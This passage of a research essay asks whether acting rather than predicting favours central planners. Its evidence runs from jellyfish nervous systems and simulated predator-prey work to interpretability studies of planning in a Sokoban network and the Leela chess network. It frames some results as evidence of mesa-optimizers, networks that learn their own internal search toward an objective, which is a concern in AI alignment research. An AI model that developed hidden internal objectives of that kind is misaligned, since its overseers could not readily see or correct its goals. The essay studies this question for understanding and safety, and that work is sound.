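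Evolution does not select for future benefits, so the later usefulness of a central brain for planning can't explain why it evolved. Gradient descent has the same limitation, which Hubinger and colleagues counted as a pressure against search. Barron and colleagues' account suggests that the parts of a planner could still develop separately, each because it makes existing behaviour more efficient or more accurate, and only later come to work together. But a model trained only to predict would also benefit from using its capacity efficiently, so it might acquire the same parts without acting.

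Barron and colleagues admit that their explanations are speculative, because brains don't fossilize. They aim only to show how the changes could have happened, and they don't claim that each of the five types is better than the last. A central brain processes information better than a nerve net, but it creates a bottleneck and is much more vulnerable to injury. A nematode can survive damage that would cripple a more complex animal.

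### Acting without a central brain

Box jellyfish are agile swimmers that may actively pursue prey, yet they have no central brain. They have four clusters of nerve cells around the edge of the bell, joined by a ring of nerves. Each cluster carries several eyes, two of which have a lens and a retina. The clusters generate the swimming rhythm and work partly independently, so the animal can steer by contracting its bell unevenly.

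Prescott nevertheless sees box jellyfish as evidence that complex behaviour requires some centralization. Box jellyfish have a nerve ring with four clusters, while the moon jellyfish *Aurelia*, a less agile swimmer, has eight clusters and no ring. The ring and the smaller number of clusters both seem to have evolved later, and another group of jellyfish also has nerve rings. Prescott therefore suspects that efficient, directed swimming forced evolution towards centralization. However, the box jellyfish's four clusters are still semi-independent, so its nervous system is far from having a single controller.

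Other jellyfish show how much coordination is possible without a centre. *Aurelia* has one nerve net for swimming and another for feeding, and activity in the feeding net can slow or speed up the swimming rhythm. In *Aglantha*, slow swimming and rapid escape share some of their circuits, and Prescott finds no part of the nervous system that specializes in choosing between them. *Polyorchis* has to contract its whole bell at once, although the nerve signal takes time to travel round it. The signal changes shape on the way, and the muscles it reaches later respond after a shorter delay, so all the muscles contract together.

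Sea stars have a ring of nerves and a nerve cord in each arm but no brain, yet their arms can carry the animal in one direction. Octopuses have large brains, but most of their neurons are in their arms, and an arm disconnected from the brain can still extend much as usual when stimulated. Barron and colleagues put octopuses in the same group as vertebrates, so a sophisticated central brain can evidently coexist with a great deal of local control.

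Slime moulds and ant colonies do not plan in Bush and colleagues' sense, but they can still solve problems that seem to call for planning. They try routes physically instead of predicting where they would lead. The slime mould *Physarum*, a single giant cell with no neurons, can find the shortest path through a maze between two pieces of food. It first fills the maze, then withdraws from the dead ends and the longer routes. Ants that take the shorter of two paths to food get back sooner, so scent builds up faster on that path and attracts more ants.

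Some of these cases are less of a problem for the central-switch argument than they seem. An ant colony can explore two paths at once because it doesn't have a single body to share, and an octopus can use different arms for different things. Redgrave and colleagues make a similar point about people, who can walk and chew gum at the same time because the two activities use different muscles. Jellyfish and sea stars are a bigger problem for the argument, because their bodies have to move as a unit and do so without a central brain.

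### The skin brain thesis

Nerve nets like those of jellyfish may also resemble the first nervous systems. Most theories of how nervous systems evolved start with a neuron connecting a sensor to a muscle. In *Moving and sensing without input and output* (2015), the philosopher Fred Keijzer argues instead that early nervous systems may first have coordinated the animal's own contracting surface and only later linked the senses to action, an idea he calls the skin brain thesis.

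The proposal begins with a sheet of cells that can contract and pass signals to their immediate neighbours, so that patterns of contraction spread across the body. Some cells later grew long extensions that carried signals further, forming a nerve net. Once signals could travel long distances, muscles could move into the body's interior, and neurons could gather into clusters and eventually brains.

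On this view, a form of touch could have developed without dedicated sense organs. A soft-bodied animal can crawl only if its contractions follow the right pattern, so it has to detect and correct disturbances to that pattern. If it pushes against a stone, the stone disturbs the pattern, and the disturbance carries information about the stone's shape. Keijzer compares this to a blind man who explores the ground with a cane and feels only the resistance in his muscles.

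In *Gastric pouches and the mucociliary sole*, Arendt, Benito-Gutierrez and colleagues (2015) reach a partly similar conclusion from the evolution of cell types. In their scenario, the first nerve net coordinated the movements of a growing body, and specialized parts evolved later, when animals with a left and a right side began to move in a more directed way. But the cells in this first net also sensed the environment, so Arendt and colleagues don't put coordination as far ahead of sensing as Keijzer does.

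Keijzer describes both the skin brain thesis and its more conventional rival as hypothetical. If the thesis is right, movement gave rise to the first nervous systems, but these were nets with no centre. Such a net had to coordinate a body's contractions, which doesn't require choosing between goals or predicting the results of actions. In that case, something more than movement must have favoured central brains, such as a need to combine several senses or to settle conflicts between distant systems.

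### What comparisons between species can establish

Related species inherit their brains from common ancestors, so we can't count each active species with a central brain as a separate piece of evidence. Coizet and colleagues report that all jawed vertebrates have basal ganglia, with much the same cell types and patterns of connection. A cod, a crow and a human therefore provide only one example of basal ganglia evolving.

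Independent origins would be better evidence, but there are few, and biologists disagree about how many. Barron and colleagues say that nervous systems may have evolved at least twice. Keijzer describes a continuing debate about whether central nervous systems evolved once or several times. Prescott mentions that brains vary so much among acoels, a group of simple worms, that brains may have evolved from nerve nets repeatedly. Repeated centralization in animals that had begun to move in similar ways would be good evidence that such movement favours centralization, but it wouldn't show that movement favours planning.

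Movement also changed alongside other things that might each favour a central brain. Andrews and Miller describe how muscles, larger bodies, image-forming eyes and predation all appeared at about the same time, around 530 million years ago. A larger body has more parts to coordinate, eyes supply more information to combine, and predators are more likely to catch animals that decide slowly. In Arendt and colleagues' scenario, better feeding allowed animals to grow larger, and two-sided bodies then made directed movement easier, so the causes are hard to separate even in theory.

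Even the sea squirt, which swims as a larva and stays put as an adult with the same genes, doesn't isolate the effect of movement on the brain. The adult also starts to feed and grows much larger, so any of these changes could explain its bigger brain. Studies of living animals can show that competent action doesn't require a central brain, and that an animal can have a central brain without planning much. To measure the effect of movement alone, researchers would need populations that differ in movement and nothing else, which they can create only in simulated evolution.

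## Simulated evolution and the conditions under which planning pays

In a simulation, researchers can vary only the environment and give every animal the same ability to act. Mugan and MacIver (2020) did this in *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators* to find out where planning helps prey survive.

### Prey that plan and prey that follow a route

The prey has to cross a 15 × 15 grid to reach safety, which takes at least 14 moves. A predator starts at a random position and moves about 1.5 times as fast. Each turn, it chases the prey with 75% probability and otherwise moves at random.

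Some prey plan by tree search, much as AlphaGo does. Before every move, they simulate their own possible moves and the predator's responses, then favour the move that tends to turn out best. At the highest setting, they simulate 5,000 states, enough to look about six moves ahead. They have a perfect map and an accurate model of the predator's behaviour. When they lose sight of the predator, they keep track of where it might be.

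Other prey rely on habit. They pick a complete route from a library of routes on which planning prey survived, favouring those that have worked before. They then follow it to the end, whatever the predator does.

In an empty arena, meant to resemble open water, Mugan and MacIver let the prey see between one and five cells ahead. Prey that could see farther survived more often, but habit did about as well as planning at every range. (They tested only 20 starting positions for the predator, so they could have missed a modest advantage.) Nearly all the survivors kept to the edges of the arena, so a route that had worked once was likely to work again.

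They then added obstacles at ten levels of clutter and let the prey see as far as the obstacles allowed. Planning clearly beat habit at the middle levels, where, by their formula, obstacles filled roughly 8–15% of the cells. There, prey could hide behind obstacles or lure the predator around them, and the best route depended on what the predator did. The two strategies did not differ significantly with less or more clutter. According to Northwestern Engineering's *Hunting in Savanna-like Landscapes May Have Poured Jet Fuel on Brain Evolution* (2020), survival was low for both kinds of prey in open and in tightly packed arenas, so the strategies performed similarly only because both did poorly.

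Mugan and MacIver also matched the arenas to natural habitats by the pattern of their gaps. Their test statistics imply that planning prey would have a higher survival rate than habit prey in roughly 72% of random pairings from land-like arenas, where 50% would mean no advantage. For arenas resembling patchy seagrass and coral reefs, the figures are at most about 59% and 57%, and neither differs reliably from 50%. The land-like group includes some arenas where planning didn't help, so the advantage must be larger in the savanna-like ones, where patches of cover alternate with open ground.

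The benefit of planning also depended on how far the prey could see. In the arenas with the most varied escape routes, prey that planned but could see only a few cells ahead did no better than prey that relied on habit and had full sight. All the prey in these simulations could act, but planning helped only when they had several promising routes and enough information to choose between them.

### How rigid the habits were

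The habit in this comparison is unusually rigid, because the prey follows a fixed route. A reflex can respond to the predator's current position without any look-ahead. In an empty arena where the animals can see each other, there are only about 50,000 combinations of positions, so a table could store a good move for each. Prey with such a table would react whenever the predator changed course. Mugan and MacIver used fixed routes because prey that learned habits by trial and error might have done worse simply because they started with less knowledge. That choice is reasonable, but it makes their results better evidence for the value of responding to the predator than for the value of planning.

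Nothing evolves in these simulations, either. They measure how much planning would help an animal that could already plan, and they give the animal a ready-made map and model of the predator.

*Achieving mouse-level strategic evasion performance using real-time computational planning* (Espinosa, Wink and colleagues, 2022) later tested two live, thirsty mice, which crossed an arena to reach water while a robot chased them and blew a puff of air at them if it got close. The mice avoided the puff on 86% of 230 runs. In a simulation of the same task, a standard planning algorithm had to sample 175,000 branches before each move to do as well, far more than it could manage in the roughly 150 milliseconds available. An algorithm that considered new branches only at certain key places, such as the boundary between enclosed and open space, needed about 100. Similarly, Mugan and MacIver had found that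 prey that planned only when entering and crossing well-connected areas, and followed habits elsewhere, survived about as often as prey that planned all the time.

An algorithm that matches the mice's success rate may still work differently from a mouse. Han, Espinosa and colleagues (2025), in *Of Mice and Machines*, trained an RL agent with a built-in planner on a simulation of the arena. It succeeded on about 80% of runs, close to the 86% for mice, but the places it visited overlapped with theirs by only 20.9%. The mice followed walls on about 70% of their runs, and the agent never did. Simulated prey also survived by keeping to the edges in the empty arena, where habit was enough, so habit may account for some of the mice's success.

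### Networks that evolve to catch blocks

In *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats* (2014), Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues let the networks themselves evolve. Each network controlled a simulated creature that moved left or right beneath falling blocks and had to catch blocks of some sizes and avoid others. The network had two sensors, up to four hidden elements and two motors, each either on or off. A genome specified the wiring and the rule each element followed. In every generation, the networks that handled the most blocks correctly left the most offspring, with random mutations. The team ran evolution 50 times for each task, for 60,000 generations each time.

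They measured each network's integration with Φ ("phi"), a quantity from integrated information theory. The theory is about consciousness, but Φ can describe a network's structure whether or not the theory is true. Roughly, the present state of a group of elements limits which states it could have been in a moment ago and which it could enter next. To calculate Φ, one divides the group in two, disables the connections running in one direction between the parts, and measures how much these limits change. Φ is the change under the least damaging division.

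If signals only flow forward through a network, there is some way to divide the network that makes no difference, so Φ is zero. Φ is also zero if the only loops run from an element back to itself. Albantakis and colleagues call such networks modular. An integrated network, with Φ above zero, needs at least two elements that influence each other.

The four tasks required different amounts of memory. The creature was three units wide with a sensor at each end, so a block of size 3 could activate both sensors at once, while blocks of size 1 and 2 could not. A network could therefore tell size 1 from size 3 using only its current sensor input, but to tell size 1 from size 2 it had to remember earlier inputs. The hardest task required memory of at least three time steps.

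| Sizes to catch | Sizes to avoid | Most successful networks | Average correlation of Φ with success during evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 13 perfect: 6 integrated, 7 modular | 0.11 |
| 1 | 2 | 22 perfect: 16 integrated, 6 modular | 0.21 |
| 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 | One integrated network was perfect for a time; the best modular network scored 96.1% | 0.27 |
| 3 and 6 | 4 and 5 | All 8 that scored above 90% were integrated; the best modular network scored 89.8% | 0.50 |

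All the networks could act, as all the prey could, but evolution strongly favoured integration only when the task required a lot of memory. Disabling one of the two motors in the easiest task increased average integration, probably because a creature that can move in only one direction has to coordinate its movements over more time steps. These networks had fewer ways to act, so how much control an agent has is a poor guide to how integrated it will become.

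Integration in these networks mainly supports memory. In one state of the best network on the hardest task, two elements together had a function that Albantakis and colleagues interpret as "keep going right". This function could keep the creature on a course without comparing that course with alternatives, so a high Φ does not show that a network had a planner. Nor does it show that a planner served many tasks, since each network performed only one.

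### Why integration helped

Integrated networks can do more with the same parts. Four hidden elements form 15 possible combinations, counting each element alone, and in an integrated network more of these combinations can do something their members can't do separately than in a modular one. Albantakis and colleagues point out that a modular network could in principle solve any task given enough elements and time. Integration was valuable here because each network could have only four hidden elements.

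A follow-up, *Fitness and neural complexity of animats exposed to environmental change* (Albantakis and Tononi, 2015), started with integrated and modular networks that had all reached perfect scores on the same task, then made the task harder by adding blocks of new sizes. When the new rules agreed with the old ones, the integrated networks lost less performance, recovered faster and were still ahead 30,000 generations later. Albantakis and Tononi relate this to the same ability to pack more mechanisms into a given number of elements and connections. They report no such advantage when the new rules were unrelated to the old ones or reversed them. Equally fit networks can therefore differ in how well they adapt, but integration seems to help most when existing mechanisms remain useful.

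### The same network with and without control

None of these experiments has a passive group. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) included one in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which trained pairs of networks on Atari games. One network chose the moves. The other had the same design and learned from the same data in the same order, but had no influence over the game. The setup copies a 1963 experiment in which two young animals saw the same things, but only the one that controlled their movement developed adequate vision.

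The passive network usually played much worse. After 100 million steps, the two networks preferred different actions in more than 75% of situations, averaged across 57 games. In another version, the passive network began as a copy of a trained player and learned from that player's games. Its play still deteriorated rapidly in all but the easiest games.

Ostrovski and colleagues attribute this mainly to gaps in the data. A competent player's games contain few of the moves it rates as bad. The passive network may overestimate one of these moves, and because it can't try the move during training, the error goes uncorrected. The passive network did better relative to the active player when that player made more random moves. Acting therefore greatly affected what the networks learned, but it did so by correcting their errors. Both networks estimated the value of each action directly, and the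 experiment did not test whether either had learned to plan.

A passive version of the block task shows that the training method also affects how a network works internally. In *Neuroevolution gives rise to more focused information transfer compared to backpropagation*, Hintze and Adami (2022) trained small networks to report the size, brightness and position of a block they saw, without moving. They trained 50 networks by simulated evolution and 50 by gradient descent until all were perfect. The evolved networks passed information between units in a more concentrated way and lost less performance when noise disrupted groups of connections. Therefore, if we compared an evolved agent with a predictor trained by gradient descent, we couldn't attribute every internal difference to acting.

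A fairer test would evolve two sets of Albantakis and colleagues' networks, one to catch the blocks and the other only to report which kind of block had fallen. Both sets would need the same inputs, because a creature that moves can change what its sensors detect and so make the task easier.

### What carries over to gradient descent

The advantage of integration depends on a shortage of parts. Brains face this shortage because their wiring and energy are limited, which is also the main reason Redgrave and colleagues gave for a central switch. A large transformer has billions of weights, and each takes the same memory and computation whether or not it does anything useful. Keeping two similar routines for two tasks is therefore little disadvantage until the network runs out of capacity. Hubinger and colleagues' argument that limited capacity favours a general search could still apply if the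 training tasks are varied enough, but the block-catching networks had only four hidden elements, so their results are little help in predicting when that happens.

Time is a tighter limit, because signals in a transformer pass through a fixed number of layers for each token, and any planning within that pass has to finish in that many steps. This could favour several planners working in parallel, since a central planner must gather information before it starts and distribute its decision afterwards. That is speculative, and a model that writes out its reasoning can continue a plan over many tokens.

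Planning also takes animals time, which Mugan and MacIver note grows exponentially with the number of steps ahead, while following a habit takes constant time. They suggest this is one reason reptiles, many of which live on land and see well, show less evidence of planning than mammals and birds, whose brains are larger and warmer. A single pass through an ordinary transformer takes about as long whether the network plans or reacts, so training puts little pressure on the network to reserve planning within a pass for difficult moments, as the more efficient simulated prey did. In written reasoning, however, every extra token takes time and computation.

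Φ doesn't carry over well to transformers. Signals flow only forward within a single pass, so Φ for that computation would be zero even if one planner directed everything the model did.

The predator-prey result should transfer better, because a fixed route fails in a patchy arena however few resources the brain needs to store it. But the same pressure could apply to a model that never acts. A network trained to predict the moves of planning prey could succeed in open arenas by learning that the prey follow the edges. In patchy arenas, where the prey's moves depend on the predator's, it might predict them best by computing the prey's best next move.

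## Planning in networks trained by reward on puzzles and games

Fixed routes work poorly in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, much as they do in a patchy arena. Sokoban is also the source of the clearest evidence that training by reward can build a planner inside a network that starts without one.

In Sokoban, the player moves one square at a time and must get four boxes onto four targets. The player can push a box but not pull it, so pushing one into a corner can make a level unsolvable. In the usual training setup, the agent earns 1 point for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing one off, earns 10 for finishing the level and loses 0.01 on every step. A computer generates the levels, and there are far too many possible layouts for a network to memorize a solution to each.

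### A network without a built-in planner

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, asked whether a network could learn to plan without any parts designed for planning, such as a world model or search procedure. Their network, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), has a memory in the shape of the board, with 32 numbers for each square in each of three layers. Each layer updates a square by combining its numbers with those of neighbouring squares, using the same weights everywhere on the board.

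The three layers run in order, and the network repeats this cycle, called a tick, three times before each move. This gives it nine rounds of updating per move, and its memory carries over to the next move. Each layer also sends a summary of its activity to every square, so information can cross the board faster than one square per round.

After a billion training steps, the DRC solved 99% of new levels. A network with about 25 times as many weights but no memory solved 96%, and three networks designed around planning solved between 56% and 84%. The DRC had trained only on levels with four boxes, but its success rate fell by just 3.5% on levels with seven.

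When Guez and colleagues made trained DRCs stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, the networks' performance on medium-difficulty levels improved by about 5%. As with any test of this kind, the extra rounds of computation may simply have let information spread across the board.

### Reading the plan

Bush and colleagues looked inside a DRC that they had trained for 250 million moves on 8 × 8 boards. It solved 97.3% of new levels. They guessed that it would plan in terms of squares, and trained probes to answer two questions about each one:

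1. Will the agent step onto this square again, and if so, from which direction?
2. Will the agent push a box off this square, and if so, in which direction?

Bush and colleagues took the correct answers from the agent's later actions. Because the answer for most squares is "never", they scored the probes with F1, which has a maximum of 1 and is high only if a probe finds most of the real cases with few false alarms.

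Probes that read the second layer's activity at a single square scored 0.91–0.93 for the four directions of a push. Matching probes given only the contents of that square on the board scored zero for three directions and 0.31 for the other. That baseline is very easy to beat, because the contents of one square carry no information about the walls around it. With a 3 × 3 patch, probes scored 0.93–0.94 on the network's activity and 0.40–0.42 on the board. For the agent's own steps, the corresponding scores were about 0.87 on the third layer's activity and 0.33–0.35 on the board.

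When Bush and colleagues drew the probes' predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and these routes developed from tick to tick. In one level, the network began with a short route that took a box down a corridor, where it would have blocked the agent from reaching another box. Within a few ticks, the network replaced this route with a longer one that avoided the corridor. In another level, it initially routed two boxes to the same target, then redirected the one that could go elsewhere. It also changed its routes when the researchers added a wall partway through a level. It formed routes even on boards that had boxes and targets but no agent, though it sometimes lost them after many steps.

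These examples come from hand-made levels, so they show that the network can revise a bad plan but not how often it does. In a broader test over 1,000 levels, Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks. Over those ticks, the routes they decoded predicted what the agent later did more and more accurately. This makes it much less likely that the extra time helps only by letting information spread.

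### Changing the plan

To test whether the agent uses these routes, Bush and colleagues edited them. Each probe has a direction in the network's activity that corresponds to an answer, such as "a box will leave this square to the right". If $g_{x,y}$ is the activity at a square and $w_k$ is the direction for answer *k*, the edit is

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k .$$

The researchers built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added "never" along the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one, then counted how often the agent solved the level by the long route.

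| Edited route | Success in layers 1, 2 and 3 | Success with random edits of similar size |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | 94.6%, 90.1%, 98.8% | 33.7%, 29.8%, 27.8% |
| The path of a box | 56.2%, 72.7%, 80.6% | 31.5%, 30.9%, 4.1% |

The box edits in the first layer are fairly weak evidence, because the random edits succeeded surprisingly often and their results varied widely. The third-layer results are much stronger. The agent also completed the whole level by the worse route instead of making just one odd move, and in the examples that Bush and colleagues examined, the decoded plan had changed to match.

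Edits could also make the agent play better. In one set of 200 levels, a box stands beside a target at the mouth of a corridor, and another box and target lie at the far end. Pushing the nearer box onto its target earns an immediate point but seals the corridor. The agent solved none of these levels when it had to move at once, but it solved most of them after a few idle steps. Edits that steered it to enter the corridor or push the near box aside had a similar effect. A network that can plan may still act shortsightedly if it has to move before its plan is ready.

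### When the plans appear

Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the network after every million moves for the first 50 million moves of training. The square-by-square plans largely formed during this period and became slightly more accurate afterwards. Copies with clearer plans also gained more from idle steps, as expected if the network uses the plans to benefit from extra time.

In a similar DRC, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) found that the benefit of idle steps emerged within 70 million steps of training, then kept growing on hard levels but shrank on medium ones. The network may still have planned on medium levels but become good enough at them that extra time helped little. It also often paused for a few steps without being made to, and its plan changed faster during those pauses.

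Bush and colleagues also found preliminary evidence of planning in a 24-block network that has no memory and computes everything in one pass, so the result doesn't depend on the DRC's repeated ticks. The network's planned routes for the boxes became clearer up to about the tenth block, and its planned routes for the agent up to about the sixteenth. This is consistent with planning where the boxes should go first, and then how the agent can get behind them. In two of the four examples they drew, the plan was complete by the tenth block.

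### How the circuit extends a route

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of how a DRC builds these routes. The network it studies has 96 channels, 32 in each layer, and each channel holds one number for every square of the board. Of these, 59 encode future movement and are called path channels. For example, a channel for "box right" is active on the squares from which a box will later move right.

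The routes grow in four stages:

1. The network activates path channels next to boxes, targets and the agent.
2. Small grids of weights, called plan extension kernels, copy that activity to the next square along. Some run forwards from boxes and some run backwards from targets. Most continue in a straight line, and weaker ones make turns.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity. The same kernels carry it back along the route and erase the steps that led to the dead end.
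4. If several directions are active on the same square, each suppresses the others until the strongest wins.

The network stores moves for the near future and moves for the distant future in separate channels, so it can plan for two boxes to cross the same square at different times without one plan overwriting the other.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested this account by erasing the information the channels carried over from earlier steps. Erasing it from the 59 path channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing it from the other 37 reduced the rate by 10.5%. Erasing it from a random 37 of the path channels still caused a 41.3% drop, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference. They also removed the kernels through which the "down" and "right" channels suppress each other, and both channels then stayed active in a level with two equally good routes. Strengthening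 the extension kernels by a factor of 1.4 enabled a network trained only on 10 × 10 boards to solve a 40 × 40 level.

The kernels contain part of a world model, since they encode where a box ends up after each kind of push. Richens and colleagues prove only that a capable agent's behaviour reveals such information. Here we can also see the network use that information to build a plan.

It is less clear whether the network evaluates its plans. It rejects blocked routes and favours those with stronger activity, which I think satisfies Bush and colleagues' definition, but it doesn't seem to add up the rewards each route would earn.

 

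The training reward includes a penalty for every step, but the path channels don't track route length. The agent tends to choose shorter routes because they connect a box to a target sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent take the longer of two paths.

They conclude that the DRC is a mesa-optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, a trained network that itself searches for ways to achieve an objective. The evidence that it searches is very good, but the evidence that it explicitly represents an objective is weaker, because any objective is spread across signals at targets, signals at obstacles and the speed at which routes grow.

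### One planner or many local ones

The DRC stores its plan square by square, and routes for different boxes can grow at the same time from both ends. Directions on each square inhibit one another, so conflicts between them are also settled locally rather than by a central switch like the one Redgrave and colleagues attribute to the vertebrate brain. With only four directions, a switch would save little wiring, since it would need 8 links and mutual inhibition needs 12.

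However, these local processes are not independent planners. Every square uses the same kernels, so damage to a kernel would affect routes all over the board. The routes also affect each other. For example, when two boxes are heading for the same target, the network redirects one of them. In the corridor levels, Bush and colleagues stopped the agent from blocking the entrance just by editing the second layer to represent that the agent would enter the corridor. This suggests that the network compares the agent's path with the boxes' paths in that layer or just afterwards. Finally, the network has to turn all its routes into one move.

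The DRC is probably best described as running one planning procedure in many places at once. On that description, its machinery is centralized, but it doesn't store or work out its plans in one central place.

Reward only partly explains this arrangement. Guez and colleagues chose a network that applies the same weights to every square and mostly passes information between neighbours, so the design guaranteed shared machinery and encouraged local storage. Training determined what the shared weights would do. The 24-block network has a similar grid structure, so we can't infer from it what training by reward would produce in a network without one.

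Experiments on Sokoban alone also can't show whether one planner would serve several tasks. Bush and colleagues trained a separate DRC on Mini PacMan, a maze game with food and ghosts, and found much weaker evidence of planning. Probes for the agent's path over the rest of the game found little, while probes for only the next 16 steps did better. The decoded paths often led to a nearby pill or a ghost that the agent could eat, and large parts of them changed as the game went on. A single network trained on both games would test centralization better, because researchers could damage its Sokoban planner and check whether it still planned in Mini PacMan.

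### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that, like AlphaGo, combines a network with tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights that treats each square as a token. It chooses each move in a single pass and reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

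The researchers started with 900,000 chess puzzles, each with a single winning move, and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker version didn't. In a typical example, White sacrifices a knight, Black takes it, and White gives checkmate with a rook. If Leela looks ahead, information about the rook's move should affect its decision to sacrifice the knight.

Three experiments support this:

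- **Replacing activity on one square.** The team replaced Leela's activity on a single square with activity from a slightly altered position. Doing this in the tenth layer, on the square where the rook would land two moves later, reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average. That is equivalent to a fall in probability from 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any unrelated square averaged only 0.55.
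- **Cutting a connection.** One part of the twelfth layer often carries information from the square of the later move to the square of the first. Setting this one connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, equivalent to a fall from 50% to 18%.
- **Reading the later move.** A probe identified the square of the player's next move after the current one with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe managed 15% on a copy of the network with random weights.

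The network also has parts specialized for particular pieces. Of its 360 attention heads (the components that move information between squares), 22 follow knight moves, 27 bishop moves and 29 rook moves. Blocking the information that the relevant heads moved out of the later move's square had a large effect in 60% of puzzles. Leela's look-ahead therefore seems to rely on many specialized parts, although they all contribute to one decision.

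Jenner and colleagues showed that Leela looks ahead, but did not test whether it compares different lines of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that it considers several lines and that it can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How far it looks depends heavily on the position. Chess favours look-ahead, and so does the selection of difficult puzzles, so Leela may rely on it much less in ordinary positions.

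### Leela predicts a planner

Leela is a poor example of what acting does to a network, because its training combines reward with prediction. In self-play, a tree search chooses each move, and the network then learns to predict how the search divided its attention. If $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search tried move *a* in position *s*, the loss for choosing moves is

$$L = -\sum_a \frac{N(s,a)}{\sum_b N(s,b)}\,\log p_\theta(a\mid s).$$

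If the search uses 600 of its 800 simulations on a knight sacrifice, the network learns to give that move a probability of 75% without running any simulations. A separate output learns to predict who won the game.

The version of Leela that Jenner and colleagues studied is even closer to pure prediction. Its training data came from a planner that acted, using searches guided by an earlier network, so its own choices had no influence on the data it learned to predict. Like the imagined network that learns to predict the moves of planning prey, it seems to have learned to do some of the planning itself. Look-ahead can therefore develop in a network that doesn't act, at least when the data come from a planner.

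### When look-ahead loses to caution

A network can also look ahead and then not use the result. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move the same Leela network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer gave the winning move but the final output did not. Under the same selection criteria, the network solved 23,601 puzzles.

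Look-ahead worked much the same way in these failures as in the successes. The later moves were still present in the network's activity and affected the probability of the right move. But 87.3% of the puzzles involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% of them the network chose a quiet move instead. Its prediction of the winner favoured the correct move in 97.0% of cases. When Sandmann and colleagues edited the network's activity to counter its late bias toward safe play, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong.

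This somewhat resembles the competing drives in shard theory. One process finds a winning sacrifice, while another favours safe moves because they are usually better. However, both developed as the network learned to predict search, and both normally help to win the game, so they are not separate goals that reward created. The finding is more relevant to what "central" means, because a planner can be active and accurate without determining what the network finally does.

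### Planning that helps only during training

MuZero, another DeepMind program, learns its own model of a game and searches with it. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) measured what the search contributes on eight tasks, including Sokoban, Go on a small board, Atari games and the control of simulated bodies. They set an untrained network's score at 0% and the score of the full program, which searches both during and after training, at 100%.

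Other versions had to act without search in the final test. With only one step of look-ahead in training, their median score was 46.7%. Deeper search raised that to 68.5% when used to work out what the network should learn, and to 66.7% when used only to choose actions during training, which gave the network better experience to learn from.

Hamrick and colleagues conclude that planning helps mostly during learning. Even during learning, agents often didn't need deep search, and looking two steps ahead worked surprisingly well in Go. Planning alone also didn't enable agents to generalize well to unfamiliar mazes.

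An agent can therefore learn much of its skill from planning and still choose its moves by habit. This weakens the argument that acting well requires a planner at the moment of decision. It doesn't prove that the networks act purely by habit, because Hamrick and colleagues did not examine their internals, and a network that learns from search may learn to look ahead, as Leela did.

The type of network also affects whether signs of planning appear. Guez and colleagues trained a more conventional recurrent network, without a grid-shaped memory, for the same reward in Sokoban. It solved 74% of levels, but a smaller version did not improve when they gave it idle steps. It may have learned a set of habits, or it may have planned in a way that couldn't use the extra time.

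### The missing comparison with imitation

To find out whether acting was necessary, researchers would need to train the same network by reward and by imitation, then test both for planning. Guez and colleagues came closest when they also trained DRCs to copy an expert's Sokoban moves. The larger DRC generalized better than the smaller one, as it had with reward. But they compared only how accurately the imitators predicted the expert's moves. They didn't report whether the imitators gained from idle steps, and the methods for decoding plans from DRCs came years later.

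The other studies described here do not make this comparison either. Bush et al. and Taufeeque et al. examined only Sokoban players trained by reward, and Jenner et al. had no version of Leela trained purely by reward. Silver et al. had two Go networks with the same design and different objectives, but the comparison they published was of how well the networks played.

The tools for a proper test now exist. One could record a trained DRC's games, train a new DRC to predict its moves, and apply the same probes, edits and idle steps to both. If the imitator also extended routes from boxes and targets, acting would not be necessary for this kind of planner to develop. The choice of expert would matter, however, because a planner's games would give the imitator thousands of examples of good plans, which the reward-trained network had to discover for itself. Training a second imitator on games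 by a player that relies on habit would help separate the effect of imitation from the effect of having a planner to imitate.

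## Planning in networks trained only to predict

Leela learned to look ahead by predicting the choices of a program that plans. Most text also comes from writers who plan. As janus argued, predicting that text accurately requires some representation of the writers' goals, so prediction could itself select for some of the mechanisms used in planning.

Suppose a poet needs a line that rhymes with "grab it" and has settled on either "rabbit" or "habit". If *g* stands for the poet's goal, the best prediction of the next word is an average over the possible goals:

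$$P(x_t\mid x_{<t})=\sum_g P(g\mid x_{<t})\,P(x_t\mid x_{<t},g).$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that after "His hunger was", a poet planning to end the line with "rabbit" writes "like" 60% of the time, and a poet planning to end it with "habit" writes "like" 5% of the time. If "rabbit" is 80% likely and "habit" 20%, the network should give "like" a probability of 49%. The network could do this by representing the possible endings before they arrive, along with how people write towards them. When the same network generates text, those representations could guide the line it writes towards an ending.

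The pressure to plan may be weak, however. Hanna and Ameisen point out that a predictor doesn't face the consequences of failing to plan. If it wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", the training text supplies "an" anyway, and "accountant" is then easy to predict. A model that had written "a" itself would have to continue from there.

### Chess without search

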